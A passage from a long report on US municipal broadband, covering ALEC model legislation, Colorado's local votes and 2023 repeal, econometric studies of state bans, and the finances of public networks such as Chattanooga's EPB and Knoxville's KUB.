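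Christopher Mitchell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance told Heaton that the money probably did not change Tillis's opinion, but might have led him, as speaker, to give the bill a higher priority. A legislature considers far more bills than it can pass, so a company may gain more from a place on the agenda than from a changed vote. The averages cannot test Mitchell's theory because they compare votes on a bill that had already reached the floor.

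Better evidence would separate the effect of money from donors' reasons for giving it. A researcher could follow the same legislators over time and see whether their votes changed when their contributions did, or compare firms whose favoured candidates narrowly won with firms whose candidates narrowly lost, since chance decides very close elections. Research by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, which the Cato Institute summarised, found that firms do not on average benefit when a candidate they funded wins, but the average may hide effects in particular industries. *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?* (de Figueiredo and Edwards 2007) found that contributions from competing telecoms interests did affect the decisions of state utility commissions. That study covers the right industry, but it concerns regulators rather than legislators, and both sides could give money, whereas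 a city that wants to build a network has no political action committee.

Contributions are also only part of what companies spend on politics. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, tallied telecoms lobbying in all fifty states and called its total conservative because nearly half the states had poor disclosure laws. Drafts of bills and correspondence between lobbyists and sponsors would be better evidence of influence than donations. For municipal broadband, the clearest evidence of that kind is the text of the bills.

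### How the text spread

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings together state lawmakers, mostly Republicans, with the corporations and trade groups that fund it. It writes model bills for the lawmakers to introduce in their own states. ALEC Exposed's *Municipal Telecommunications Private Industry Safeguards Act Exposed* reproduces ALEC's model bill on municipal networks, which an ALEC task force adopted on 9 August 2002. According to the Center for Public Integrity, AT&T, Comcast, Time Warner Cable and Verizon have all donated to ALEC, and some of their executives have held leadership positions on its committees and boards.

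Much of ALEC's model came from Utah, although critics often describe the model as the source of the state laws. Representative Greg Curtis introduced the Utah Legislature's *Municipal Cable Television and Public Telecommunications Services Act* (2001) in February 2001, eighteen months before ALEC adopted the model. The two texts match almost line by line. Both require a city to hire a "feasibility consultant", who has 180 days to report and must supply a summary no longer than a page. They also share a revenue test, a requirement for two hearings at least seven days apart, and nearly the same ballot question.

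ALEC's version contains an apparent copying error. One clause refers to limits on transferring money in "Subsections (1)(d) and (e)", but ALEC's list stops at (d). In Utah's longer list, items (d) and (e) are the two limits on transfers. Either ALEC adapted the Utah bill or both came from a common draft. Missouri's 1997 ban and Tennessee's 1999 law are older than both, so ALEC's model did not start the movement.

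ALEC's model bill probably helped the movement spread. FAIR, a media watchdog critical of ALEC, reported that the text appeared in many states, often under the title "Fair Competition Act" or "Local Government Fair Competition Act". After the FCC overrode most of North Carolina's law in 2015, the Center for Public Integrity compared that law with the model and found six provisions that it called nearly identical. They cover territory, pricing, legal compliance, subsidies, hearings and referendums.

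ALEC's model and North Carolina's House Bill 129 share a list of topics, but their rules differ in strictness. Under ALEC's model, a city council "may call an election", while North Carolina requires one before a city borrows. ALEC asks for hearings seven days apart, and North Carolina asks for thirty days. ALEC's price floor covers a network's actual costs and the taxes a private company would pay, and North Carolina adds a private company's cost of capital. However, ALEC's feasibility test is stricter than anything in House Bill 129, because the network must be able to cover its costs and bond payments in its first year as well as over five years. The invented network in the previous section would have failed that test by a wide margin.

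North Carolina's legislators therefore seem to have drawn on the same set of proposals as ALEC without copying its bill. This is weaker evidence of outside authorship than a word-for-word match, but it makes it unlikely that the sponsors arrived at their rules independently. Time Warner Cable operated in many states, and a company that faces the same kind of rival in each has good reason to bring the same proposals to each legislature.

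### The incumbents' case

ALEC's fullest statement of the argument is its *Statement of Principles on Municipal and Government-Owned Networks*, which its board re-approved in December 2024. ALEC accepts that a city may have reason to build a network where no private company offers service or has an incentive to, but it objects to cities competing with companies that already offer service.

One argument for the restrictions is that city networks compete unfairly. A city can borrow more cheaply than a private company and pays lower taxes. It may also cover its network's losses with money from electricity customers, who have no choice of supplier, while a private company has no such captive revenue. ALEC therefore wants a separate entity with its own employees to operate the network, so that the electric utility's customers do not end up paying for broadband. Governor Perdue and the supporters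 of House Bill 129 accepted much of this argument. McGuireWoods Consulting's *NCGA Week in Review* (2011) describes the bill's supporters as wanting cities to face the same rules as private companies.

ALEC also argues that public networks put taxpayers at risk. If one fails, residents are left with the debt, even those who never subscribed, whereas shareholders bear the losses of private broadband companies, which ALEC says have invested $1.5 trillion of "at-risk capital" over two decades. It adds that many cities lack a sustainable business plan or the money for later upgrades, and that public networks have "a record of failure", though its statement doesn't count the failures. ALEC wants cities to seek private bids and then a partnership before building, to measure demand, and to show that revenue will repay the bonds. It also wants anyone in the local broadband business to be able to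 sue a city that breaks the rules, without posting the security that usually compensates the other side if a court wrongly halts a project.

The strongest part of the case for the restrictions is the city's conflict of interest. A cable company needs a city's permission to dig up its streets, and often needs space on its poles. If the city also sells broadband, the company must ask a competitor for permits, and that competitor can delay them, charge more or learn where the company plans to build, which a private rival could not do. A fairly simple remedy is a law requiring the city to apply the same fees, permits and deadlines to itself and to everyone else. ALEC's model contains such a rule, and a state could adopt that rule without the rest of the model. Colorado eventually did something close to that.

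Supporters also say the restrictions empower residents. Bartlett Cleland, an ALEC member, told the Center for Public Integrity that a referendum gives citizens a say in decisions that affect them. Colorado tested that idea for years.

### Colorado's local votes

In 2005 the telephone company Qwest, with help from Comcast, pushed for a Colorado law that would have banned municipal broadband. According to the Colorado Sun (2023), a lobbyist for the Colorado Municipal League, which represents the state's cities and towns, slowed the bill until its passage was in doubt. The bill's supporters then made a deal under which Senate Bill 152 would forbid public networks unless local voters gave permission.

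Longmont, a city with its own electric utility and some fibre from the 1990s, was the first to put the question to voters, in November 2009. Opponents led by the cable industry raised more than $200,000. State rules barred the city from campaigning for the measure, and no citizens' group had formed to do so. The measure lost by 12 percentage points.

The city tried again in 2011, this time with a ballot question that mentioned the existing fibre and included the words "without increasing taxes". A citizens' group campaigned, and publicity about Google's plans for its own fast network helped. The measure won 61 per cent of the vote, about 17 points more than in 2009. Two years later voters approved a $45.3 million bond to build the network.

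No other community in the state voted to keep the restriction. By November 2022, the Sun reports, 122 towns and about 40 counties had opted out, some with 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the vote. All eighteen communities that voted in November 2017 opted out, according to Community Networks' *Colorado communities overwhelming reclaim local authority, reject telecom monopolies via ballot initiatives* (2017).

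Most of these votes gave a city the right to consider a network, which did not directly threaten any company, and many of the cities had no plan to build one. Lakewood opted out in 2019 and then arranged for Google Fiber to build a private network. Pueblo opted out in 2022 because a private fibre company worried that working with the city might break the law. The easy victories are therefore weak evidence that voters would have approved a specific network at a specific cost. Councils also choose when to put a question on the ballot, and usually avoid votes they expect to lose.

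Fort Collins, which had already opted out, faced a harder campaign in November 2017, when it asked voters to let the council set up a broadband utility and issue up to $150 million in bonds. Three days before the vote, the Associated Press (2017) reported that opponents had spent more than $451,000, including $175,000 from the state cable association, to which Comcast belonged. Disclosures after the election put the total at just over $900,000, about twice the amount reported before the vote. Fortune (2017) reported that most of the money came from the cable association, and that the citizens' group on the other side spent $15,000. New America's *Fort Collins Community Overcomes Long Odds, Wins Municipal Broadband Vote* says the opposition's spending nearly doubled the previous record for a single local referendum.

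The measure passed with 57 per cent of the vote, 21,641 to 16,228 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Comcast, CenturyLink smacked down in Colo*, 2017). Opponents had spent about $55 for each vote they received, and supporters about 69 cents. Money clearly did not decide the outcome, but it may have reduced the margin, because Fort Collins approved its network by much less than most communities approved opting out. However, a vote on $150 million of debt would probably have been closer than an opt-out vote even without a campaign.

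Longmont and Fort Collins had several advantages. Both cities owned an electric utility, residents were unhappy with their existing service, and volunteers organised the campaigns that the cities could not legally run. The timing also favoured the industry's critics, who in 2009 had faced the view that fast broadband was a luxury.

### The four rollbacks

Four states loosened their laws between 2021 and 2024.

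| State | Year | Party controlling the legislature | Main restriction before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 2021 | Republican | Most cities without an electric utility could not offer internet service |
| Washington | 2021 | Democratic | Public utility districts could sell only wholesale |
| Colorado | 2023 | Democratic | A city or county needed a local vote |
| Minnesota | 2024 | Democratic | A city needed a 65 per cent vote to run a telephone service |

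Arkansas first loosened its ban for some municipal networks in 2019, according to Community Networks' *Preemption Detente*. The pandemic prompted further changes there and changes in Washington, according to Community Networks' *Colorado Repeal Of Community Broadband Ban A Turning Point Decades In The Making*, because school closures and home working exposed how many households lacked a usable connection. Kevin Bommer, head of the Colorado Municipal League, remembered parents driving children to a library or a Walmart car park to do homework on its Wi-Fi.

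Colorado's repeal is the best documented. The BEAD money described earlier directly triggered it. Before the repeal, the state's broadband office did not fund projects in communities that had not opted out of the restriction, because a local vote might fail and stop the project. Many of the communities still covered were small and rural, and an election cost between $5,000 and $40,000. The federal agency running BEAD said its rules would not delay money to states with restrictions. Colorado's own law put its grants at risk, so a state agency that wanted to spend the money began advocating to change the law.

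Bommer said the industry had accepted the idea of ending the votes before, but it always wanted something in return and the league refused to trade. By 2023 the requirement protected the companies very little, since almost every community that voted had opted out. Jeff Weist, who had represented the cable association in 2005 and still did, called repeal "long overdue". The legislature kept the rule that bars a city from using its regulatory powers to favour its own network, the protection for which the companies had the best argument, and Weist welcomed that decision.

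The lobbying records match this account. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* (2023) lists no one as opposing the repeal. AT&T, Charter, Comcast and Verizon registered only as "monitoring" it, though AT&T alone accounted for nine of the filings. The first committee hearing took 22 minutes. Six witnesses spoke in favour and Weist took a neutral position, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB23-183* (2023).

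The bill had two sponsors from each party, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Local Government Provision Of Communications Services* (2023) records votes of 31 to 4 in the Senate and 48 to 14 in the House. The House roll call, the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2023), shows that all fourteen votes against repeal came from Republicans and that only four Republicans voted for it. The fourteen opponents voted no even though the cable industry was no longer asking them to. That supports what Tillis's spokesman said about North Carolina, that some legislators oppose municipal broadband on principle and would do so without contributions.

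The repeals went furthest where a restriction had already left room for public networks. Washington's utility districts were running wholesale networks, Arkansas let some cities with electric utilities sell internet service, and Colorado's cities could opt out by local vote. People who already ran networks could testify that they worked, and legislators could loosen a rule without making a drastic change. But North Carolina, Tennessee and Utah kept their restrictions despite having well-known municipal networks.

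### Attempts that failed

The companies did not always win. Democrats rejected bills in North Carolina, and an attempt at a national ban also failed. *Legislation Aims to Stop Muni Wi-Fi* (Mark, 2005) reported that Representative Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican and former executive of the telephone company Southwestern Bell, wanted to forbid public networks wherever a private company offered a similar service. His bill did not become law, and the question stayed with the states. In Colorado, after almost 50 communities opted out in a single autumn, legislators proposed a bill that would have made opting out harder, according to Community Networks. Communities continued to opt out until 2022.

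O'Boyle and Mitchell point out that the companies can bring a bill back every year and need to win only once. Cities then need a majority to repeal the law, while the companies can concentrate on defending it. House Bill 129 fits this pattern closely. The companies needed four years to get it passed, and it has outlasted both the FCC's attempt to override it and pressure from BEAD.

Even so, fewer states now preempt municipal broadband. Bauer and Herpolsheimer (2025), in *Five Year Review*, tracked state preemption of local government in more than ten policy areas from 2019 to 2024. The number of areas the average state preempted rose from three to four, and the number of preempting states fell only in municipal broadband and elections. The fall in broadband was small, from nineteen states to sixteen by the previous section's count, and the states that left the list mostly had milder laws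 than those that stayed.

### Coalitions and party control

City and county governments sided with public broadband in every well-recorded fight. In Colorado they formed most of the coalition for repeal. The lobbying filings list the Colorado Municipal League, the association of counties, a regional group from the rural northwest, and individual counties as politically different as Boulder and Douglas. Municipal utilities, the state's technology trade association, and Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, also registered support. The Colorado Telecommunications Association, which represents small telephone companies, supported the repeal. The industry can divide on this issue because a small company may gain from partnering with a city that a national cable company sees as a rival.

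Other groups had less influence than their interest in broadband might suggest. The Boulder Chamber and an association of libraries only monitored the bill, and no school district registered a position. Schools influenced the debate mainly through the pandemic stories about pupils without internet access. Not all rural legislators supported repeal. Richard Holtorf, a Republican who represented part of Colorado's eastern plains, voted against it, although many of the communities that stood to benefit were in that region.

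Electric utilities gave the public side experience and existing fibre, but did not always unite it. In Colorado, the municipal utilities lobbied for a law that would help every community. In North Carolina, exemptions for Wilson and the other existing networks let the bill's sponsors satisfy the strongest cities while restricting all the others.

Party control explains part of the pattern. Republicans took control just before House Bill 129 passed, and three of the four rollbacks happened under Democrats. But the fourth, in Arkansas, happened under Republicans, and Colorado adopted its restriction in 2005, when Democrats controlled both chambers. Democrats also held Michigan's legislature and governorship in 2023 and 2024, while the BEAD money was on its way, and left the state's bidding rule in place.

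## Econometric studies of municipal broadband and of bans on it

Simply comparing states with and without restrictions on municipal broadband would give a misleading estimate of what the restrictions do, because the two groups also differ in income, density and terrain, and a legislature may pass its law in response to the service its state already has. Some researchers address this by following counties or towns over time. Others fit a model of the market to the decisions that companies and cities made, then use it to simulate a ban.

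### Bans and broadband availability

Whitacre and Gallardo (2020), in *State broadband policy*, followed 3,140 counties from 2012 to 2018. For each county and year, they calculated the share of residents who could buy fibre, the share who could buy a fixed connection of 25 megabits per second down and 3 up (then the FCC's definition of broadband), and the share with at least two providers at that speed. They took their list of state laws from a Pew Charitable Trusts database and emailed state broadband officials to check it. Officials in 31 states replied.

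Their central equation, in simplified form, is:

availability this year = ρ × availability last year + γ × restriction last year + other county traits

Here ρ is the part of last year's availability that carries over, and γ is the effect of a state restriction on municipal or cooperative networks. A restriction is estimated to lower basic broadband availability by 3.1 percentage points, fibre availability by 2.2 points and the share of residents with two or more providers by 1.8 points. In the rural parts of counties, it is estimated to lower basic availability by 3.7 points and has no detectable effect on competition.

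An ordinary regression would give a biased estimate of γ. A county with lasting advantages, such as flat ground near a city, has high availability every year, so last year's figure partly reflects those advantages. The law may also be a response to poor service rather than its cause. Whitacre and Gallardo therefore used system GMM (generalised method of moments), which estimates the equation in levels and in year-to-year changes together. Using changes removes any county trait that stays constant.

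Both forms rely on instruments, which are variables that influence the law and affect broadband only through it. Most of the instruments are earlier values of the model's own variables. The two political instruments are the share of a state's legislators who are Republican and the gap between the shares of its residents who call themselves conservative and liberal in Gallup surveys. If Republican legislatures pass more restrictions and affect broadband in no other way, any difference in availability that follows the party share must come from the laws.

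Legislatures that restrict municipal broadband probably affect broadband in other ways too, because they also set taxes, permit rules and the terms for using utility poles, all of which change the cost of building. Whitacre and Gallardo controlled for state grants and state broadband offices but not for these. The laws also barely changed during the seven years they studied. The share of states with restrictions fell from 44 to 40 per cent, a net change of about two states, and North Carolina's law was already in force when the data began. The estimates must therefore rely on a few changes in the laws or on lasting differences between states, which are hard to separate from the states' other characteristics.

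Each law covers a whole state, so the 3,140 counties are not independent tests of its effect. When Whitacre and Gallardo ran the same model on the fifty states, the effect of restrictions disappeared. This is only weak evidence that the laws do nothing, because most of the control variables also lost significance and the instruments failed a standard test of validity. Still, the county result has no support at the state level.

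The raw trends don't provide much support either. Basic availability grew at similar rates in counties with and without restrictions. Fibre grew faster in counties without them, as the regression implies, but competition was higher in the restricted states, contrary to the regression.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Because availability carries over from year to year, a permanent restriction reduces availability more in the long run than in its first year. The formula γ/(1 − ρ) gives a long-run loss of 5.5 points for basic service and 9 points for fibre. Fibre reached only 25 per cent of residents in the average county in 2018, so nine points would be a very large loss. Municipal networks are probably too few to account for it directly. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's count of 700 communities averaging 16,000 people implies about 11 million residents, or 3 per cent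 of the country, and many of them could already buy cable service. However, these averages weight rural and urban counties equally, and the restrictions include limits on electric cooperatives, which serve rural areas.

Measurement error makes the estimate less certain. The FCC counted a whole census block as served if one household in it could get service, and Whitacre and Gallardo cite research finding that this overstated availability by as much as 20 per cent. Whitacre and Gallardo also coded every restriction as simply present or absent, so Nebraska's ban counts the same as a referendum requirement. A 2005 study by Scott Wallsten found no effect of these laws on broadband use. The evidence suggests that restrictions probably reduce availability somewhat, but the three-point estimate is a rough guess.

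### What private companies do when a city might enter

A restriction could also reduce availability by reducing the threat that private companies face from public competition. *Fighting City Hall* (Seamans 2012) tested this with data on more than 3,000 cable television systems. Cable companies upgraded their systems faster where a city was a potential entrant, and they responded more strongly to a possible municipal rival than to a possible private one. They were then slower to sell the new products that the upgrade made possible. A company that upgraded to meet demand would want to sell those products quickly, so the delay suggests that the companies upgraded to keep the city out.

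Skiti (2020), in *Institutional entry barriers and spatial technology diffusion*, found that incumbents are slower to adopt new technology where rules restrict entry by public and other non-private providers. The effect is weaker for national companies and where other private firms already compete. Skiti's earlier working paper, *Entry Barriers and Technological Innovation in Broadband*, explains the design, which compares incumbents on either side of a boundary between two sets of entry rules. Towns near such a boundary are probably similar in most other ways, so this comparison is more convincing than one between whole states.

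A city's actual entry may have the opposite effect to the threat of entry. Landgraf (2020) tested whether incumbents raise their speeds to deter a city from entering or underinvest in response, using the fact that cities with their own electric utilities can enter more easily unless state law stops them. According to CGO's *Reinvigorating communities will take more than broadband*, the study found that private cable and telephone companies offer lower maximum speeds where a municipal service exists. Once a city has built a network, a company can no longer keep it out by upgrading, and it has fewer customers to pay for an upgrade. Some of this association could instead arise because cities tend to build where private service is already slow.

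Wilson, Xiao and Orazem (2018), in *Entry Threat, Entry Delay, and Internet Speed*, studied private internet providers from 1999 to 2007 and found that the threat of further entrants delayed a company's entry into a market more often than it sped it up. Companies that have not yet built a network can wait or go elsewhere, whereas the cable companies Seamans studied already had one to protect. The threat of a municipal network may therefore lead an incumbent to upgrade while discouraging new private competitors from entering.

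### Wilson's simulated ban

A ban on municipal networks has two opposite effects on private investment. It ends crowding out, because a private company may build where a city would have, but it also ends the investment companies make to deter cities from building. Kyle Wilson (2025) estimated both effects in a single model in *Does Public Competition Crowd Out Private Investment?*

He first estimated demand, using household surveys and a dataset of internet plans to measure how much households value each type of connection and how they respond to price. These estimates predict how many customers each provider in a town would win and how much profit it would earn. They also give the consumer surplus, the difference between what households are willing to pay and what they do pay.

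He then modelled the decision to build. Each company chooses whether to enter a market and which technology to adopt, taking into account what its rivals may do later. Private companies seek profit, while cities seek a combination of profit and consumer welfare. Wilson (2016), in a working paper with the same title, estimated that combination from the data instead of assuming one. The model's estimates are the costs and motives that best explain the observed decisions.

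Finally, he removed cities from the model and let private companies decide again, knowing no city could enter. Crowding out was larger than preemptive investment, so a ban increases private investment in fibre. Consumers and cities still lose $27 billion over ten years, while private companies gain $23 billion.

A ban can increase private investment and still do harm, because crowding out measures only the loss of private networks. Suppose that ten towns build public fibre. Private companies would otherwise have built in four of them (crowding out), and fear of public entry leads companies to build in three other towns (preemptive investment). A ban would raise the number of towns with private fibre from three to four but cut the number with any fibre from thirteen to four.

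In his published paper, Wilson finds that public competition reduces private investment, but his earlier results showed the opposite. In a 2021 interview with Pomona College's *Q&A*, he said that about one in five municipal networks stood where a private company would otherwise have built fibre within twenty years, and that each municipal network came with another 1.7 upgrades that private companies made because of the threat of public competition. By those figures, 100 municipal networks would displace 20 private ones and prompt 170 private upgrades, a large net increase in private investment.

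The estimated cost of a ban also changed. In 2016 Wilson estimated that a ban in thirty states would cost consumers $1.11 billion over twenty years. The published estimate is almost fifty times as large per year, but it also includes municipal profits, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Crowding out and preemptive investment are both hard to estimate because neither can be observed directly. An upgrade made because a company fears that a city will build a network looks the same as one made for ordinary commercial reasons, and the model separates them only by predicting what the company would have done without that threat. Different data or different assumptions about companies' expectations could therefore change the estimated balance between the two effects. The published estimate deserves more weight than the earlier ones because it is final and passed journal review, but the reversal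 from those earlier results is a reason to treat the balance as unsettled.

The effect on total welfare is also uncertain. Wilson's estimates imply a net loss of $4 billion, the difference between a $27 billion loss to consumers and cities and a $23 billion gain to private companies. If the loss to consumers and cities were 15 per cent smaller than Wilson estimated, there would be no net loss. In this model, the ban mostly moves money from consumers and cities to private companies.

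### Zou's municipal network in Boston

Zou's result was less favourable to municipal networks. Her model covers the Boston area from 2015 to 2019, when Verizon was expanding its fibre network, the smaller company RCN was also building, and Comcast sold cable service throughout the area. In the model, companies set prices and speeds and decide every six months which neighbourhoods to enter and whether to upgrade. Households choose among the available plans, and their preferences vary with income and family size.

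Zou then simulated a city-owned fibre network. The abstract reports that it expands fibre access by 10 per cent but "ultimately reduces total welfare" because private competitors cut their investment. The detailed results are milder:

| Outcome with the municipal network | Change |
|---|---|
| Households with access to fibre | +8.0% |
| Investment by cable companies | −8.9% |
| Consumer surplus, all households | −0.5% |
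| Consumer surplus from fibre | +1.5% |
| Profits, including the city's | +4.0% |
| Total surplus | +0.6% |

Total surplus, the sum of consumer surplus and profits, rises slightly in this table, which contradicts the abstract. Two months earlier, Zou (2025), in *Optimal Network Competition in US Broadband*, had reported that the main cable company cut its upgrades by 87 per cent, consumers lost 3 per cent and total surplus fell by 0.05 per cent. The estimate of the cable company's response fell from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent between drafts, so it is not yet firm enough to guide policy. Total surplus hardly changes in either draft.

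Zou argues that consumers lose because the cable company has less reason to compete on speed when the city invests less in upgrades. Cable plans get slower, and cable customers far outnumber the households that gain fibre. Low-income households lose most because they are more likely to stay with cable, while the city extends fibre into less dense neighbourhoods with higher incomes.

Zou and Wilson disagree mostly because they made different comparisons. In Wilson's simulation, a ban removes public networks from markets where they would have competed with private ones. In Zou's, the city takes Verizon's place, with Verizon's costs and existing lines, so the number of competitors doesn't rise. Zou's result therefore concerns who owns the fibre network, and a city that added a network to a market would probably have a different effect. In her model, removing RCN from Boston lowered consumer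 surplus by 7.8 per cent and total surplus by 13.3 per cent, so an additional city network that behaved like RCN would produce large gains.

In Zou's model, the city chooses where to build to maximise the total benefit from fibre, ignoring cable customers, but sets prices as a profit-maximising company would. This assumption rules out the lower prices that supporters expect from public ownership. In Wilson's working paper, cities care about consumers as well as profit. Boston is also an unusual place to test municipal broadband, because most municipal networks serve small towns where a private company may have no plans for fibre.

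Both economists find that public entry reduces private investment on balance, but they disagree about whether consumers lose as a result.

Zou's preferred policy is to make incumbents lease their lines to competitors. With fees based on British practice, consumer surplus rises by 12 per cent and total surplus by 14 per cent, though the incumbents invest less. The policy resembles an open-access wholesale network, except that private companies own the lines.

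### Jobs and local growth

City officials often justify a municipal network by the jobs it will bring. Sarah Oh of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, looked for such benefits across the country by matching towns that had municipal networks with similar towns that did not (*Study Looks for Economic Effects of Municipal Broadband, Finds None*, 2020). She compared changes in broadband subscriptions, unemployment and the share of adults in the labour force, and found no statistically significant effect on any of them.

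Cities that build networks may differ from those that don't, so Oh also used the partisan lean of the local congressional district as an instrument, and got the same result. This instrument shares a weakness with Whitacre and Gallardo's political instruments, since a district's politics also reflect its density, education and industries, which affect employment. Her sample was also small. Only 71 of 528 public networks had reported usable data to the FCC, so a modest benefit could easily go undetected.

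The most specific dispute is over Chattanooga. Its electric utility, EPB, paid for a 2025 report by Bento Lobo, a finance professor, and William Plank, an EPB employee, which credits the network with creating or saving 10,420 jobs over fifteen years. Ford (2026), in *When Narratives Replace Evidence*, shows that this figure depends on a misreading of a 2020 paper by Lobo, Alam and Brian Whitacre, who also studied the state laws. The figure uses the paper's estimate that fast broadband lowered unemployment by 0.26 percentage points, which is an average for all Tennessee counties. The effect was 0.45 points in rural counties, but close to zero and not statistically significant in urban counties, including Chattanooga's.

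Ford then made his own estimate using a synthetic control, a weighted average of other Tennessee counties that matched employment in Chattanooga's county before the network. He used the average's later employment to estimate what would have happened without the network. The county had 3,749 fewer jobs a year than this estimate between 2011 and 2019, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier study by Ford and Alan Seals also found no benefit across nine labour market outcomes, including wages and self-employment.

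Ford is right that the figure of 10,420 jobs lacks support, but his estimate cannot rule it out. His reported t-statistic of −0.44 implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 20,000 fewer jobs to 13,000 more. Data from a single county are too limited to detect an effect of a few thousand jobs in a workforce of about 200,000. The available studies therefore give no good reason to expect a municipal network to increase employment where private broadband already exists, but they can't show that it never does.

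### Ford's case against subsidised entry

George Ford, chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a Washington research group, is the leading academic opponent of municipal networks that compete with private ones. In testimony to Congress, *Written Statement of George S. Ford, PhD* (2021), he argued that the number of broadband companies in a market depends on costs and demand. In his view, if another network needs a subsidy, the market cannot support it, and the public pays to duplicate existing lines. Because he thinks a first network brings far more benefit than a third, he would limit public networks to places that have none, and even there he would rather subsidise private companies. He added that building costs often fall on a city's electricity customers, including poor households that may not buy broadband.

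His 2016 report, which the Benton Institute summarises in *The Impact of Government-Owned Broadband Networks on Private Investment and Consumer Welfare*, also called subsidised networks "prone to be predatory" and a "poison pill" for private investment. Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive a rival out. Economists usually doubt that private companies do this often, because the predator must later raise prices enough to recover its losses, and high prices attract new rivals. A city may not have to recover its losses if taxpayers or electricity customers cover them, so it could keep prices below cost for longer. A private company that expects this may stop investing before any price war begins.

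The predation argument depends on cities pricing below cost, but Ford himself told Congress that municipal networks charge no less than their private competitors. If he is right, predation can't be common. Whitacre and Gallardo, by contrast, cite 2017 research in which public providers typically offered cheaper plans. Cheaper plans alone don't show predation, because a city that borrows at low interest rates and accepts a small profit can charge less without losing money.

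The claim that a subsidy proves a network to be uneconomic is also too strong, because some of a network's benefits never appear in its revenue. Ford accepts this as a reason to subsidise places without service. It is a weaker reason where service exists, since one good network already gives a town most of these benefits, and the employment studies support Ford on this point. But a competitor also lowers prices and raises speeds for people who never switch to it. Zou's simulation of Boston without RCN suggests that this gain can exceed the cost of duplicated lines, at least in a dense city.

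His strongest claim is that public entry reduces private investment, and both Wilson's published result and Zou's support it. That alone does not justify a ban, because in Wilson's model the ban increases private investment but leaves the country slightly worse off.

Ford's older study of Florida reached the opposite conclusion, finding strong evidence that public investment in communications stimulated private entry. Community Networks' *crowd out* attributes this reversal to a change in his employer's position. An economist's employer is a reason to check the work but does not show that it is wrong. The same applies to the Chattanooga job estimates, which EPB paid for. The two conclusions may also be compatible. The Florida study proposed that public networks help private companies partly by creating wholesale markets. A city that leases lines to private companies lowers their costs, but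 it takes their customers if it sells to households instead.

### Political survival

These studies measure availability, speed, consumer surplus, profit and employment. None of them examines how long public networks last or which ones keep their legal authority. Zou's model doesn't allow any provider to leave the market, so her municipal network cannot fail or be sold as Provo's was. Wilson's model takes the ban as given, and Whitacre and Gallardo assume that a state's politics affect its law but that broadband does not affect its politics. In practice, residents' experience of broadband can change the politics, as it did in Colorado during the pandemic.

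A policy can also do well on these measures without leaving a public network behind. If a cable company upgrades because the city threatens to build, consumer surplus rises and the city may drop its plans. Residents then have better service, but there is no public utility, workforce or customers with a reason to oppose a later ban.

A study of how long municipal networks survive would follow every network from its launch, including those that cities sold or closed, and compare survival under different laws, debts and forms of ownership. It would have to account for the exemptions that legislatures often give existing networks, as North Carolina's did. Networks under the strictest laws may then appear to last longest, because the only ones left are those that were already built and could be defended.

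## Public networks that lasted, failed or were confined

The econometric studies lack evidence on survival, so it comes from histories and accounts of individual networks. In most cases, survival depended on how many customers a network won and on who covered its costs while it was winning them. City electric utilities have generally done best at both winning customers and covering costs, although Provo had a city electric utility and still gave up its network.

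### Chattanooga and Knoxville

EPB, Chattanooga's electric utility, is an enterprise fund of the city, so it keeps its own accounts and is funded by customers' payments instead of taxes. Between 2008 and 2012 it built its fibre network together with an automated electric grid. The project cost about $390 million, according to ITIF's *Broadband Myths*, a critical review from a Washington think tank. EPB raised $229 million from bonds, $111 million from a federal grant and $50 million from a loan by its electric division. Comcast and AT&T already served the city. Comcast and the state's cable association sued to stop the project and failed.

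EPB's electric business carried most of the risk. In June 2014, according to figures cited by ITIF, only $4.8 million of EPB's $282.5 million debt depended on the fibre network's revenue. Electricity revenue secured the rest, which kept the interest rate low. *Municipal Fiber in the United States* (Yoo, Lambert and Pfenninger, 2021) explains that the electric division also paid for construction and charged the fibre business according to its use of the lines. The fibre business therefore owed little while it had few customers.

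Longe (2026), in *Public Networks, Private Costs*, a critique for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls this funding an anomaly that no other city can repeat. Mitchell (2017), in *Correcting Community Fiber Fallacies*, argues that the grant was for EPB's electric business, which bought 1,400 automatic switches at $50,000 each. The switches did not help EPB sell internet service, but an automated grid needs communication lines, so the electric business had its own reason to pay for fibre that the broadband business could share.

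EPB had 124,000 broadband customers in June 2025, equal to 61 per cent of its electric customers, according to the Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury's *Report on Broadband Plans and Operations*. EPB reports that its fibre business earned $195.1 million that financial year and spent $157.5 million, including transfers to the city. The utility has high credit ratings, although the rating agency Fitch downgraded it when it took on the fibre project. In July 2026 it began offering 5-gigabit service throughout its area (Hughes, 2026, *EPB launches new 5 Gig service*). Chattanooga's city council still supports EPB's borrowing, and in November 2026 it unanimously approved up to $150 million in bonds for the electric grid (Boan, 2026, *Chattanooga approves $150M in bonds for EPB grid expansion and improvement*).

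EPB's main limit is that state law still confines its network to its electric service area, where most households already subscribe. Fibre revenue grew by only 1.1 per cent in 2025.

Knoxville's utility, KUB, follows the same model but is at a much earlier stage. By June 2025 it had 22,416 broadband customers, about 10 per cent of its electric customers. The broadband business lost $3.9 million that year and owed $23.9 million more than it owned. Early losses are normal, and the comptroller's office judged the plan feasible in 2021. KUB's *February 2026 Board Presentation* (2026) shows the fibre business $2.3 million ahead of its cash budget. Lyon (2022), an opponent, pointed to a downgrade by the rating agency S&P and to planned increases in electric rates. Chattanooga recovered from a downgrade, but it is too early to tell whether Knoxville will.

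Whether electric customers gain or lose from these networks is disputed. In a study cited by Longe, Ford found that networks funded through electric utility debt raised electricity rates in four Tennessee cities by about 5.4 per cent. EPB has said that its rates would be 7 per cent higher without its fibre business. Tennessee forbids subsidies from electricity to broadband but allows broadband profits to support electricity, so a network can burden electric customers early through shared debt and help them later, while they bear the risk throughout.

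### Wilson and Lafayette

Wilson, North Carolina, also owned an electric utility. According to Greenlight (2024), the city's broadband service, both incumbents declined to help the city build a fibre network. Wilson borrowed $31.8 million, began selling service in June 2008, and could reach every home and business inside the city limits by 2009. Greenlight took about ten years to reach 10,000 subscribers in a city of roughly 20,000 homes, according to Community Networks' *Wilson's Greenlight Community Broadband Now Serves 10,000 Subscribers*.

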